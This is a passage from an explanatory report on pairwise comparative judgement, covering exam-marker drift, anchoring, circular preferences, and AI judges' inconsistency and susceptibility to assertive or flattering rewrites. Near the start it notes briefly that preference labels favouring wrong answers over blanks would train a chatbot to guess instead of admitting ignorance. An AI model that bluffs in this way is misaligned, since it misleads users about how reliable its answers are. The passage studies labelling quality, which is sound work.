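| No crossings-out or stray insertions | +0.95 | 0.776 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the change had no effect. Only the result for blanks is below the usual threshold of 0.05, and with four features tested on ten scripts each, even that result is uncertain. It fits an earlier experiment with chemistry scripts, in which blanks lowered marks by about two, although that difference was not statistically significant.

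If the estimates are right, under the Bradley–Terry model a script with wrong answers would beat the same script with those answers left blank about 74% of the time, even though both deserve the same mark. A clear copy would beat a hard-to-read copy about 72% of the time. Part of the handwriting effect may be legitimate, since examiners can't credit an answer they can't read. But one examiner remarked that the writing in a script was "lovely, which does help a marker".

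If annotators who label AI training data also prefer a wrong answer to a blank, their labels will reward a chatbot for guessing instead of admitting that it does not know.

Chambers and Cunningham tested only experts, whose task was unusually hard because they had to compare scripts from two different years' exams. Novices may be swayed more easily because they can use less of the content, but none of these experiments measured how much more easily.

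### Why some groups succeeded and others failed

The following table puts the non-experts' results side by side. The last column uses the arcsine formula, so it is an estimate.

| Judges and work | Agreement among judges | Correlation with experts | Same order on a random pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics students, calculus scripts | 0.72 between halves | 0.77 | 78% |
| Novices, calculus scripts | SSR 0.97 (adaptive) | 0.64 | 72% |
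| Non-mathematicians, explanations of proof | 0.39 between halves | 0.54 | 68% |
| Pupils comparing, fractions | 0.86 between schools | 0.85 | 82% |
| Pupils scoring, fractions | −0.02 between schools | 0.07 | 52% |
| Prolific judges, learners' essays | SSR 0.94 (adaptive) | 0.90 | 86% |
| Crowd judges, 400 essays | 68% alignment with ranking | 0.40 | 63% |

Some groups may have done better because they knew some of the subject, because the work they compared varied widely in quality, or because its quality showed in surface features.

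**Partial knowledge.** Two studies, one by Jones and Alcock and one by Davies and colleagues, give fairly direct evidence that knowledge helps, because each had people with different amounts of knowledge judge the same texts. The calculus students agreed with the experts more than the novices did, and the mathematicians agreed with each other more than the non-mathematicians did. Jones and Inglis report the same pattern across their group's studies, where students usually fell between outsiders and experts in both reliability and agreement with experts. The most successful non-experts in the table also knew something relevant. The pupils had the correct order of the fractions, and the Prolific judges were native speakers.

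The claim that a wide range of quality raises the correlation is mostly an inference from comparing different studies. None of these experiments varied the range while keeping the judges, the length of the texts and the pairing method the same. The arithmetic makes some effect almost certain, however, so a high correlation on a mixed set of work is little evidence that judges can order close pairs correctly. Developers may often need labels for close pairs. Meta's annotators, for example, compared answers from two variants of the same chat model.

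**Quality that shows on the surface.** Chambers and Cunningham varied appearance only for experts. The evidence that novices relied on appearance comes from the file sizes, the interviews and the lower agreement on typeset texts, and none of it shows that appearance caused their choices. Appearance is still the most likely reason that people who knew no calculus agreed with mathematicians on about 72% of pairs. In the impression model, judges who are even slightly sensitive to quality will tend to choose the better script when appearance favours it or is about equal. The calculus scripts often met that condition, because the stronger ones tended to be longer.

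None of these researchers gave novices a set of work in which the weaker items looked better. The calculus scripts contain some pairs like this by chance, since the weaker script would have had the larger file in about 35% of random pairs. If the novices usually chose the stronger script in those pairs, they must have perceived something besides length. If they usually chose the larger file, their agreement with the experts depended on students who understood more also writing more.

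## How judges change over time

Most of the judges discussed so far worked on a single exercise lasting days or weeks. Exam marking and AI labelling can continue for years, and judges may change their standards in that time, which researchers call rater drift. *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, a dissertation by Park (2011), describes how raters can "unintentionally redefine their scoring criteria or standards over time".

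A judge's severity, accuracy and criteria can each drift. A marker whose severity drifts might give every script two marks fewer than before. If accuracy drifts, the average mark may stay the same while individual marks become more or less erratic. A marker whose criteria drift starts to value different things, such as fluent writing over correct facts. In the impression model, severity drift is a change in the severity term, accuracy drift is a change in the noise or the sensitivity k, and criteria drift is a change in the weights a judge gives to different features.

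### What exam studies have measured

Severity is the easiest of these to study. Researchers give markers scripts whose marks a panel has already agreed on, and measure how far above or below those marks the markers score at different dates.

Studies differ on whether markers become harsher over time. Congdon and McQueen (2000) followed markers for a week as they scored writing by 8,285 primary school pupils. Baird, Hayes and colleagues (2013), in *Marker effects and examination reliability*, report that nine of the ten markers became harsher and one became more lenient, although Park gives the number of markers as 16. Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, found no general trend towards harshness or leniency in marking for England's national curriculum tests, but individual markers varied a lot from one time to another.

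When researchers report the size of the drift, it is usually small. A 2009 University of Bristol report, *Changes in the severity of marking*, followed markers of a national English test through five checks. On the shorter writing task, new markers began 0.9 marks too harsh on average and experienced markers 0.4 marks too harsh. By the fifth check, new markers had become more lenient by about half a mark and experienced markers by about a quarter of a mark, which brought both groups closer to the agreed marks. The markers knew that someone was checking their work and that they could lose their jobs, which may have kept them careful.

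*Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* describes a more controlled test, in which examiners in clinical exams scored recorded student performances at different points in the sequence. They gave the same recordings 1.3 points (6.2%) less when they saw them late instead of early, so the students could not have caused the difference.

Over longer periods, a marker's past severity becomes a poor predictor of their later severity. Baird and colleagues found no drift within each year's marking of two exams in England, but markers' severity correlated only moderately between years in geography and not significantly in psychology. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) reports that individual raters were also unstable in a national English-language exam that ran from 2002 to 2014. Park describes a study of clinical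 exams in which correcting for each rater's severity worked for a month or two but could do more harm than good after five or six months.

Judges' accuracy can also drift. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, analysed scores from a 2002 English literature exam for American high school students, using data on 101 raters and 28 check essays. Some raters became significantly more or less accurate as scoring went on, and others changed how they used the points on the scale. A small proportion also drifted in severity, though Baird and colleagues note that this usually meant one unusual check rather than a steady trend.

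A loss of accuracy probably does more damage than a change in severity, because a statistical model can add two marks back to a harsh marker's scores but cannot recover a distinction the marker failed to make. In Park's simulations, changes in severity had little effect on how well a model sorted essays into the right score categories, while changes in raters' ability to tell good essays from bad ones had a larger effect.

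These studies provide much less evidence about changes in criteria. Suppose a marker begins to reward fluency, and so gives fluent essays two marks too many and clumsy ones two marks too few. If half the check essays are fluent and half are clumsy, the marker's average severity does not change, and the new preference looks like a loss of accuracy. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to test markers repeatedly over time with check essays that differ only in fluency, like the altered scripts that Chambers and Cunningham used to test the effect of handwriting.

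### Which changes cancel in a comparison

Suppose a judge privately scores two answers on accuracy and fluency. Answer A gets 7 points for accuracy and 5 for fluency, and answer B gets 5 and 8. In January the judge counts accuracy double, so A wins by 19 to 18. By June the judge gives both the same weight, and B wins by 13 to 12.

| When and how the judge compares | Answer A | Answer B | Choice |
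|---|---|---|---|
| January, accuracy counts double | 19 | 18 | A |
| Same criteria, but 3 points harsher | 16 | 15 | A |
| June, accuracy and fluency count equally | 12 | 13 | B |

The extra harshness lowers both totals by 3, so the choice stays the same. If the judge had instead graded the answers separately, B before becoming harsher and A afterwards, B would have scored 18 and A 16, reversing their order.

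The change in criteria does not cancel out in the comparison, because it affects the two answers differently. If a developer pooled equal numbers of choices from January and June, each answer would win half the time, and the Bradley–Terry model would give them equal scores even though the judge never thought they were equally good.

A loss of accuracy does not cancel out either. In the impression model, the judge with k = 1 and b = 0 was right 76% of the time. If the noise in each impression doubles, that judge is right only 64% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry scores would be about half as far apart, although neither item has changed.

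### A ranking has no fixed zero

Comparison removes the effect of judges' severity by giving up any fixed standard. Only the differences between scores matter, so a whole pool of work can get worse without changing the results. Suppose a school compares its pupils' essays each year, and one year every essay is a full grade worse than its counterpart the year before. The gaps between essays are the same, so the judges make the same choices, and the scores and scale separation reliability don't change. If the school gives an A to the top tenth, it would award as many As as before.

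The same can happen with preference labels. If a new version of a chatbot invents more references than the old one, annotators comparing two of its answers will still prefer one of them. A reward model can learn from their labels that fewer invented references are better, but the labels don't show that the number has gone up. Meta's separate safety labels avoided this problem because annotators could mark both responses as unsafe.

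### Anchors and the judgments behind them

An anchor is an item of known standard that ties a ranking to a fixed grade. Suppose examiners have already agreed that one old script deserves 40 marks and another deserves 60. The organisers mix both into a new comparison exercise, where they receive Bradley–Terry scores of −1 and 1. If marks rise in a straight line with scores, then

mark = 50 + 10 × score

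and a new script with a score of 0.5 gets 55 marks. If the new scripts are worse than last year's, they will lose to the anchors more often and receive lower marks.

Exam organisations use a similar check for ordinary marking. ETS, an American testing organisation, says the usual approach is to have raters from a later occasion rescore a sample of responses from an earlier one. The same method can compare human raters with an automated scoring system.

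Using old scripts as anchors doesn't protect against a change in criteria, because judges apply their current criteria to the anchors too. If judges have come to prefer fluent writing and this year's scripts are more fluent, the new scripts will beat the anchors even if their content is no better. A change in how the anchors rank against each other would be a warning sign, but it can only appear if the anchors differ in fluency.

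Someone also has to grade the anchors. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), fifteen specialists did this for 150 Chinese paintings, with five specialists for each type of painting. They judged overall quality and four other aspects, such as composition and brush technique. They first rated each painting from 1 to 5, then compared pairs from the same set after a two-day break.

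The experts used the rating scale very differently, even though they could look at reference paintings for each level throughout. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of ratings, and another in 81%.

The experts agreed more when comparing than when rating. Their rankings scored 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). But comparing took about 108 hours in total and rating about 7, so each ranking from comparisons was based on far more work.

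Zhao and colleagues converted the ratings into choices on the same pairs to compare individual judgments more fairly. Agreement beyond chance was 0.373 for direct comparisons and 0.306 for the converted ratings. Some of this smaller gap may come from the five-point scale, on which two paintings often get the same score. The experts had also seen all the paintings before they began comparing. Because there is no answer key for beauty, these figures measure only reliability.

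Zhao and colleagues then used the ratings to supply what the comparisons lacked. For each type of painting and each aspect, they looked for up to two paintings at each of levels 2, 3 and 4 on which the experts' ratings agreed most closely. These became the anchors. The comparisons determined the order of the paintings, and a curve fitted to the anchors converted the results to the 1–5 scale:

score = 1 + 4 / (1 + e^−(a × q + b))

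Here q is a painting's score from the comparisons, and a and b stretch and shift the curve to fit the anchors. Scores from two statistical methods differed by an average of 0.157 points with anchors and 0.282 without them. Some of this closer agreement is expected because both methods used the same anchors, and it doesn't show that the anchors' own grades were right.

Zhao and colleagues' method makes good use of a few reliable grades, but it depends on having them. If annotators cannot grade technical answers, their ratings cannot provide trustworthy anchors, even when the annotators agree closely. The anchors would have to come from another source, such as computer-checked proofs.

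### Comparing exams from different years

Exam boards want a grade to mean the same thing each year, but they write new questions every year, and one year's paper may be harder than another's. If the new paper is five marks harder, the mark needed for each grade should be five marks lower. Boards can sometimes estimate the difference statistically from students who took both papers or from questions that appear in both. When they have neither, they can ask examiners to compare scripts from the two years.

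In a method called simplified pairs, each examiner sees an old script beside a new one and chooses the better performance, allowing for the difficulty of the questions. The scripts already have marks, which the examiners cannot see. A computer then estimates how the choice depends on D, the new script's mark minus the old script's mark:

P(examiner picks the new script) = 1 / (1 + e^−(p + q × D))

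The probability is 50% when D = −p/q. If that happens at D = −5, examiners regard a new script as equal to an old one that scored five marks more, which implies that the new paper is five marks harder. Each script needs to appear in only one pair, because the method doesn't rank the scripts.

Benton, Leech and Hughes (2020), in *Does comparative judgement of scripts provide an effective means of maintaining standards*, tested whether examiners can allow for differences in difficulty, using a mathematics exam where the true difference was known. They split a 100-mark paper that 16,345 pupils had taken into two halves, the second of which was 5 marks harder. Six examiners each compared 50 pairs of scripts, and their choices implied a difference of 3.4 marks, give or take about one mark. The examiners correctly treated the second half as harder but allowed for only about two thirds of the difference.

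The exam board also tried the method on two chemistry papers, each out of 60, and the result was much worse. One paper was 5.4 marks harder, judging by the marks of 10,043 pupils who took both. The five examiners' choices implied that it was 1.3 marks easier, although the margin of error included no difference. A board that relied on those choices would have set the grade boundaries for the harder paper nearly 7 marks too high.

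All five chemistry examiners tended to pick scripts with higher marks, so they were not choosing carelessly. One followed the marks so closely that they had probably re-marked every script and then applied a fixed belief that the harder paper was about 4 marks easier. The examiners could recognise a better script but could not judge how hard the papers were. However, the papers covered different topics, so pupils' marks may not be a perfect measure of relative difficulty.

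*Evaluating accuracy and bias of different comparative judgment equating methods* (2025) reports a larger test by Ofqual researchers. They used the National Reference Test, which a sample of 16-year-olds in England takes each year. Its booklets share blocks of questions, so statisticians can estimate precisely how hard each booklet is. The researchers picked pairs of booklets with no questions in common and ran 17 exercises with 48 examiners.

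In English, which was marked out of 25, the examiners' results were on average within one mark of the statistical ones. This was an easy test, because the writing tasks were equally difficult and no adjustment was needed. In mathematics, the average error was nearly 2 marks out of 50 with simplified pairs, and about 1 mark when examiners compared a smaller set of scripts repeatedly.

These errors look small, but the mathematics booklets differed in difficulty by at most about 2 marks at the grade boundaries studied. Assuming that the booklets were all equally hard would also have produced errors of no more than about 2 marks. The close match is therefore weak evidence that examiners can adjust for difficulty.

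The researchers looked separately at the few boundaries where the mathematics booklets differed in difficulty by more than 1.5 marks. When the new booklet was easier, the examiners' choices set its grade boundary too low, so students would have received the grade too easily. On average, the choices implied that the easier booklet was harder. When the new booklet was harder, the repeated comparisons again did not fully reflect the difference, but simplified pairs showed no clear bias.

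When the researchers repeated exercises with different examiners and scripts, the results were largely the same, and the mathematics boundaries moved by only about one mark on average. So examiners can agree on a comparison between years and still share a mistaken view of how hard the questions were. The researchers suggest the method may be useful where statistical evidence is weak, but advise caution because of this bias.

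AI developers can avoid this problem by having annotators compare answers to the same prompt. To compare this year's model with last year's, they can give both the same prompts. If the models answer different prompts, annotators have to adjust for difficulty, which experienced examiners found hard.

### Drift in AI preference labels

People who grade AI outputs can also change their criteria as they work. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) studied developers who graded a language model's outputs to build automatic checks. The developers needed criteria before they could grade, but grading changed their idea of what the criteria should be, an effect the researchers called criteria drift. They also found that some criteria depended on the particular outputs a person had seen, which makes it hard to write a complete rubric in advance.

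This kind of drift can improve the labels. For example, an annotator who discovers that a chatbot invents references may start checking for them. But a developer who pools labels from before and after the change will train the model on labels that contradict each other. Drift can also make the labels worse when the annotator cannot check the work. Someone who reads hundreds of tidy AI-written proofs might come to treat tidiness as a sign of a good proof.

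A change in who the annotators are can change the labels, even if each annotator's judgment stays the same. Suppose that in January 80% of a company's annotators are programmers, who choose a short, correct piece of code. The other 20% choose a longer one that does not work. The correct code wins 80% of the time and leads by 1.39 points in the Bradley–Terry model. By June, new hires have reduced the programmers' share to 40%, so the correct code wins 40% of the time and trails by 0.41 points. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* reports a related problem in exams, where past data on raters became less useful as the group's membership changed.

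The models can also improve, and the answers in a pair may then become closer in quality. In the impression model, suppose an annotator with k = 1 and b = 0.5 compares two answers, and the worse one leads by 0.8 units on length. When the better answer is one unit higher in quality, the annotator is right 66% of the time. If the quality gap shrinks to 0.2 and the length gap stays the same, the annotator is right only 44% of the time. The annotator's sensitivity and tastes haven't changed, but the length gap now outweighs the quality gap.

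A developer could look for changes in its annotators by giving them the same set of pairs every few months, using pairs for which the better answer is known from another source. This would show the effect of new hires or new criteria if the pairs differ in the relevant features. It would not show the effect of answers becoming closer in quality, because annotators would still do well on the old, easier pairs. To measure that effect, the developer needs new test pairs from the latest models and a way to establish which answer in each pair is better.

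## Circular and unstable preferences

A developer who doesn't know the right answers can still check whether the judges contradict themselves. If a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking of the three fits all these choices. This circular pattern is called intransitivity.

### Counting circular triads

Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the method of paired comparisons*, measured a judge's consistency by counting circular triads, which are sets of three items whose comparisons form a circle. If a judge compares every pair among n items, and item i wins sᵢ times, the number of circular triads is

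T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2

The first term counts all the sets of three. The second counts the sets in which one item beats both of the others, and these are exactly the sets that aren't circular. The coefficient of consistency then compares T with the largest number of circular triads possible:

ζ = 1 − T/T_max

T_max is (n³ − n)/24 when n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 when it is even. A ζ of 1 means the choices fit a ranking perfectly.

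For example, suppose seven answers win 6, 5, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons. Of the 35 sets of three, 32 aren't circular, so T is 3. The maximum is 14, so ζ is 0.79. According to cut-offs reproduced in Iida's *Ordinality Consistency Test about Items and Notation of a Pairwise Comparison Matrix*, a judge who flips a coin for every pair would make three or fewer circular triads less than 5% of the time.

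On average, the coin-flipping judge makes a quarter of all triads circular. Three comparisons can turn out in eight equally likely ways, and two of those are circles, one in each direction. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*, also analyse a judge who picks the better of any two items with the same probability p. Their formulas imply that the share of circular triads is

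p × (1 − p)

If a judge picks the better of two items with probability p, independently each time, the chance that their choices among three items form a cycle is p(1 − p). This is 25% when p is 0.5 and 9% when p is 0.9. But it is also 9% when p is 0.1, so a judge who is nearly always wrong looks as consistent as one who is nearly always right.

If no two texts are the same length, a judge who always picks the longer one produces no circular triads, because the lengths form a ranking. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Can LLMs Rank?* that their consistency checks cannot detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent. A low count of circular triads is therefore no evidence that the labels are valid, although a high count is a sign that something is wrong with them.

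### Where circles come from

The simplest cause of circular preferences is random error. When answers are so close in quality that the judge is more or less guessing, some of the guesses will form a circle. Repeating the comparisons and taking the majority gradually removes these circles.

Repeating the comparisons doesn't help if the judge weighs several qualities differently from pair to pair. For example, a judge might notice a difference in accuracy only when it is at least two points, and otherwise pick the longer answer.

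| Answer | Accuracy | Words |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 300 |
| B | 6 | 400 |
| C | 5 | 500 |

The judge prefers B to A and C to B because the differences in accuracy are too small to notice, so the longer answer wins. But the judge prefers A to C, because that difference is large enough to notice. The same cycle appears every time the comparisons are repeated. The judge is like the mathematician from a neighbouring field, who can catch a serious error in a proof but not a subtle one.

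Circles can also appear when a developer pools judges who are each perfectly consistent. Suppose one judge cares most about accuracy, another about clarity and a third about brevity, and they rank three answers like this:

| Judge | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

Three judges can prefer A to B by two votes to one, B to C by two to one, and C to A by two to one, without any of them making a mistake or contradicting themselves. The Marquis de Condorcet described this voting paradox in 1785.

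If three judges each picked one of the six possible rankings of three items at random, the majority preference would be circular in 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 6% of the time, compared with 25% if a coin flip decided each pair.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measurements of AI models, such as accuracy, running time and output length, as votes on which model is better. Circular preferences were widespread when accuracy and efficiency measures were combined, which suggests that asking for the "best" answer without saying what matters most can produce them too.

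### Tversky's gambles

The psychologist Amos Tversky set out to show in 1969, in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, that individuals can have circular preferences of their own. The main experiment used five gambles, each with a chance of winning a single prize:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 |

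Tversky showed participants each gamble's chance of winning as a shaded part of a circle instead of a number, so gambles with slightly different chances looked almost equally likely to win. He expected participants to pick the larger prize when the chances looked similar, but the better chance when the difference was obvious. If gambles A to E are ordered so that the prize falls as the chance of winning rises, someone who chooses this way prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E, but E to A.

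Tversky first screened 18 students and kept eight who seemed inclined to make circular choices. These eight then compared every pair 20 times, and most of them showed the predicted pattern. Tversky found similar circular choices in a second experiment, on choosing between college applicants. These results show that circular choices can be systematic, but because Tversky selected the participants, we can infer little about how common such choices are.

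Tversky's test relied on weak stochastic transitivity, the condition that someone who usually prefers A to B and B to C also usually prefers A to C. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that people can break this condition without ever having a circular preference. A person may rank the gambles differently depending on how cautious or bold they feel. Over many repetitions, the totals of their choices can then form a circle, as with the three judges above.

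They proposed a test that allows for changes of mind. Any one ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A". If a person always chooses according to some ranking, even one that changes from moment to moment, then

P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) + P(C beats A) ≤ 2

The three pooled judges reach this limit exactly, since each of the three probabilities is two thirds and they add up to 2. For a person who always chose in a circle, the sum would be 3. Regenwetter and colleagues ran a new experiment with gambles like Tversky's and found that a mixture of consistent rankings could explain nearly all of the participants' choices.

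The psychologist Michael Birnbaum objected that this analysis assumes a person's repeated choices are independent, and that totals can hide circular preferences. Someone whose choices go around a circle in one direction half the time and in the other direction the rest of the time would choose each gamble in a pair 50% of the time. Their total would be 1.5, well within the limit, even though every set of choices was circular. The new results greatly weaken the evidence that people often have stable circular preferences, but they don't prove that people never do.

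The dispute matters less to developers than to psychologists, because no single ranking fits the labels whether an annotator has circular preferences or switches between consistent ones.

### Circular choices by AI judges

AI models now label many of the comparisons that developers use for training and testing. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Xu, Ruis and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, both now old, as judges. For each instruction in the AlpacaEval set, they had the judge compare every pair of answers from three AI models in both orders, then averaged the results.

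Two other papers report similar measurements. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) used detailed answers to open-ended questions, and *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) used UltraFeedback, a general set of AI answers.

| Judge | Study | Circular choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 4–8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 21–23% |
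| GPT-4o | Jahan and colleagues | 4.7% |
| Llama 4 | Jahan and colleagues | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Jahan and colleagues | 15.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | Tripathi and colleagues | 7.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | Tripathi and colleagues | 10.8% |

Rates of circular preferences can be compared safely only within a study, because the studies used different answers and methods. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was close to the 25% expected from coin-flipping, and on more than 96% of the instructions, at least one of its verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places. GPT-4-Turbo was much more consistent, and its preferences were circular most often when the three models whose answers it compared were about equally good.

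Position bias did not cause all the circular choices. GPT-4-Turbo still made some on instructions where swapping the order of the answers changed none of its verdicts. Of the several remedies Xu and colleagues tried, giving the judge a checklist reduced circular choices slightly. Asking it to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased circular choices, so improving one measure of consistency can worsen another.

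Pokharel and colleagues found a similar conflict when they had three small open models decide which of two people should get priority for housing or emergency care. On all four sets of cases, the Llama model had the fewest circular preferences within a run, while the Qwen model produced the most similar rankings from one run to the next. Even useless choices can be free of circles, as when a judge follows one random ranking throughout a run and a new one in the next.

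Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that AI judges' contradictions have a structure, much as Regenwetter and colleagues argued for people. They had seven open models repeatedly compare every pair of 50 items on four tasks: city populations, isotope half-lives, jokes, and which person a runaway car should hit. In nearly all cases, no single ranking with random noise could explain the choices, even when the question's wording and order stayed the same.

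A mixture of several consistent rankings usually predicted new comparisons at least as well as a single ranking. Some of these rankings seem to reflect particular confusions. For example, one model placed Denver near New York in two of its rankings of city size, but 41st out of 50 in the main one. However, Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully distinguish a mixture of rankings from errors correlated across comparisons.

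Comparable rates for people are harder to find, partly because common ways of collecting human labels cannot reveal circular preferences. Meta's annotators saw two answers to each prompt, and a circle requires at least three. Most of the 1.3 million human preferences that Jahan and colleagues assembled come from votes on websites such as Reddit. In these data, one comment counts as preferred to another if it appeared later but has a higher score. This rule cannot produce a circle, whatever the readers thought, because the preferred comment always has the higher score.

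Chawla and colleagues did analyse human choices in the runaway-car dilemmas, and these also fitted a mixture. In the largest component, with a weight of 59%, choices favoured saving children and pregnant women. In another, with 26%, they favoured saving doctors and executives, and the remaining 15% followed neither pattern. These weights estimate how opinion divides, not how often choices are circular, but such disagreement can produce circular majority preferences.

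### Verdicts that change with style

A judge whose preferences are not circular can still be easy to sway. Tripathi and colleagues measured how easily AI judges are swayed by recording which of two answers a judge preferred, then having an AI rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering. They told this AI to leave the facts unchanged, including any mistakes. They ran the same test on judges that scored each answer separately from 1 to 7.

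Verdicts changed in about 35% of cases when the judges compared the answers, but in 9% when they scored each answer separately. The four judges ranged from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the larger ones' verdicts were not clearly more stable.

The coarse scale could explain part of the difference, because a slight change in the judge's impression may not move a score from 5 to 6. In a test with pairs of equally good answers, the judges gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. When they compared the answers, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although the instructions allowed ties. If two answers are equally good, a judge who is forced or nearly forced to choose does so based on style.

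In a further experiment, Tripathi and colleagues paired an answer that followed three formatting instructions with one that broke some of them. Comparisons and scores both usually identified the better answer, especially when the worse one broke several instructions. When the worse answer broke only one or two, making it more assertive sharply reduced the accuracy of comparisons but hardly affected the scores. This suggests that scoring wasn't merely less sensitive than comparison.

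This is evidence against a simplification in the impression model, which gives a surface feature the same weight b in both methods. Seeing two answers together may make a difference in tone more noticeable and so increase b. Comparison would then make a shared bias worse, rather than just failing to remove it.

The result is limited evidence about judges who cannot grade the work. An AI judge can check whether an answer has three paragraphs, but someone who cannot follow a proof has no sound basis for scoring it.

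### What circles do to scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item one score, so it cannot represent circular preferences. If the three judges above compare every pair equally often, their pooled comparisons give A, B and C the same score, which hides the judges' disagreement.

An uneven circle can do more harm. In the following example, the judges compare each pair equally often:

| Comparison | Judges' choices | Bradley–Terry prediction |
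|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 37% |
| B beats C | 70% | 47% |
| C beats A | 90% | 67% |

C gets the highest score because it beats A so often. But the judges prefer B to C 70% of the time, and the model predicts the wrong winner in two of the three pairs. Training a chatbot on these scores would push it towards C.

When preferences are circular, the ranking also depends on which pairs the developer compares. Suppose evaluators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two thirds of the time. If the developer never compares C with A, A ranks first and C last. Leaving out a different pair would put a different answer first.

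Xu and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in rankings of AI models. AlpacaEval ranks models by how often they beat one fixed opponent. When the researchers used each of 20 models in turn as the opponent, only 20% of the models kept the same place in all 20 rankings. They then had every model face every other model and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the results. This raised the correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 0.81 to 0.85.

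Correcting AlpacaEval for answer length raised its correlation with the human ranking from 0.81 to 0.95. The human ranking had already been adjusted for style, which favours such a correction. Still, a consistent preference for longer answers distorted AlpacaEval's ranking much more than reliance on a single opponent did.

Another approach is to discard circular labels. *ELSPR* (2025) does this to clean the data used to train AI judges, and *Voting with the Graph* (2025) treats circles in AI feedback mainly as noise, while granting that some are genuine. Discarding circular labels makes sense when they come from guessing, but it can also remove correct ones. The judge who notices only large differences in accuracy made one correct choice, A over C. If a filter removed that choice to break the circle, the remaining labels would be consistent, but they would rank the answers by length, with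 the least accurate one first.

### Learning without one score per item

Some training methods avoid the problem by not scoring each answer individually. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Rémi Munos and colleagues train a preference model, which reads two answers to a prompt and predicts how often judges would prefer the first. This model can represent circular preferences because it predicts each pair separately.

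The chatbot then needs a different goal, since there is no score to maximise. Munos and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a way of answering that no alternative beats more than half the time. With the percentages in the table above, the equilibrium is to give answer A 29% of the time, B 57% and C 14%. This mixture wins exactly half the time against any one of the three answers. It gives B most often, whereas the Bradley–Terry scores favoured C. In practice, these methods also keep the chatbot close to its earlier behaviour, so it wouldn't reach this mixture exactly.

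Gokul Swamy and colleagues simplified the approach in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). Their system produces several outputs, compares them and rewards each according to the share of comparisons it wins. *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset and colleagues, 2024) also trains on comparisons among a model's own answers to try to reach the same kind of equilibrium.

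These methods represent judges' preferences more faithfully, which helps when people have legitimate but conflicting tastes, but they don't make the preferences valid. If every judge picks the longer answer, the longest answer beats all the others, and the equilibrium is to give that answer every time.

### Whether harder tasks produce more circles

Circular preferences won't necessarily become more common when judges reach the limit of their expertise, so a developer can't rely on them as a warning. If a judge starts guessing and accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, the share of circular triads rises from 9% to 25%. If the judge instead judges by length alone, there will be none. The most persistent circles may come from judges who can see some real differences but not others.

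Chawla and colleagues' data allow a fairly direct check with AI models, because two of their tasks have known answers and differ in difficulty. Comparing city populations is relatively easy, and comparing half-lives is hard. The figures below measure how far the choices departed from strong stochastic transitivity, beyond what noise would explain. Under this condition, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C.

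| Model | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.017 | 0.019 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.017 | 0.021 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.011 | 0.031 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.063 | 0.077 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.030 | 0.055 |

All six models were less consistent on the harder task, though the difference was small for GPT-OSS. Difficulty may not be the only reason, because the tasks also differ in subject and in how the items are spaced. The measure also counts cases that aren't circular, where A still beats C but less often than expected. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) explains that the Bradley–Terry model requires a strong condition that these cases violate, so they still make its scores less accurate.

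Chawla and colleagues suggest that models with partial knowledge of half-lives switch between several rankings, while models without it settle on one uninformative ranking. Their results only partly support this. A single ranking was the best fit for three models, but one of them, OLMo, had the largest departures from consistency in the table.

Results from human novices are also mixed. Those who judged calculus scripts chose very consistently, while those who judged typeset explanations of proof often disagreed. Neither study counted circular triads, but the calculus study suggests that such a count would fail to identify some of the least knowledgeable judges.

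## Experts and lay readers comparing AI outputs

Counting circular choices shows whether a judge is consistent, but not whether the judge picks the better answer. Researchers can test whether judges pick the better answer by asking an AI model for a strong answer and a weaker one, then seeing which one the judges prefer. *JudgmentBench* (2026), by researchers at Stanford University and the AI companies Snorkel AI and Harvey, did this with legal work and had the same lawyers both compare and score the outputs.

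### Lawyers judging AI-written legal work

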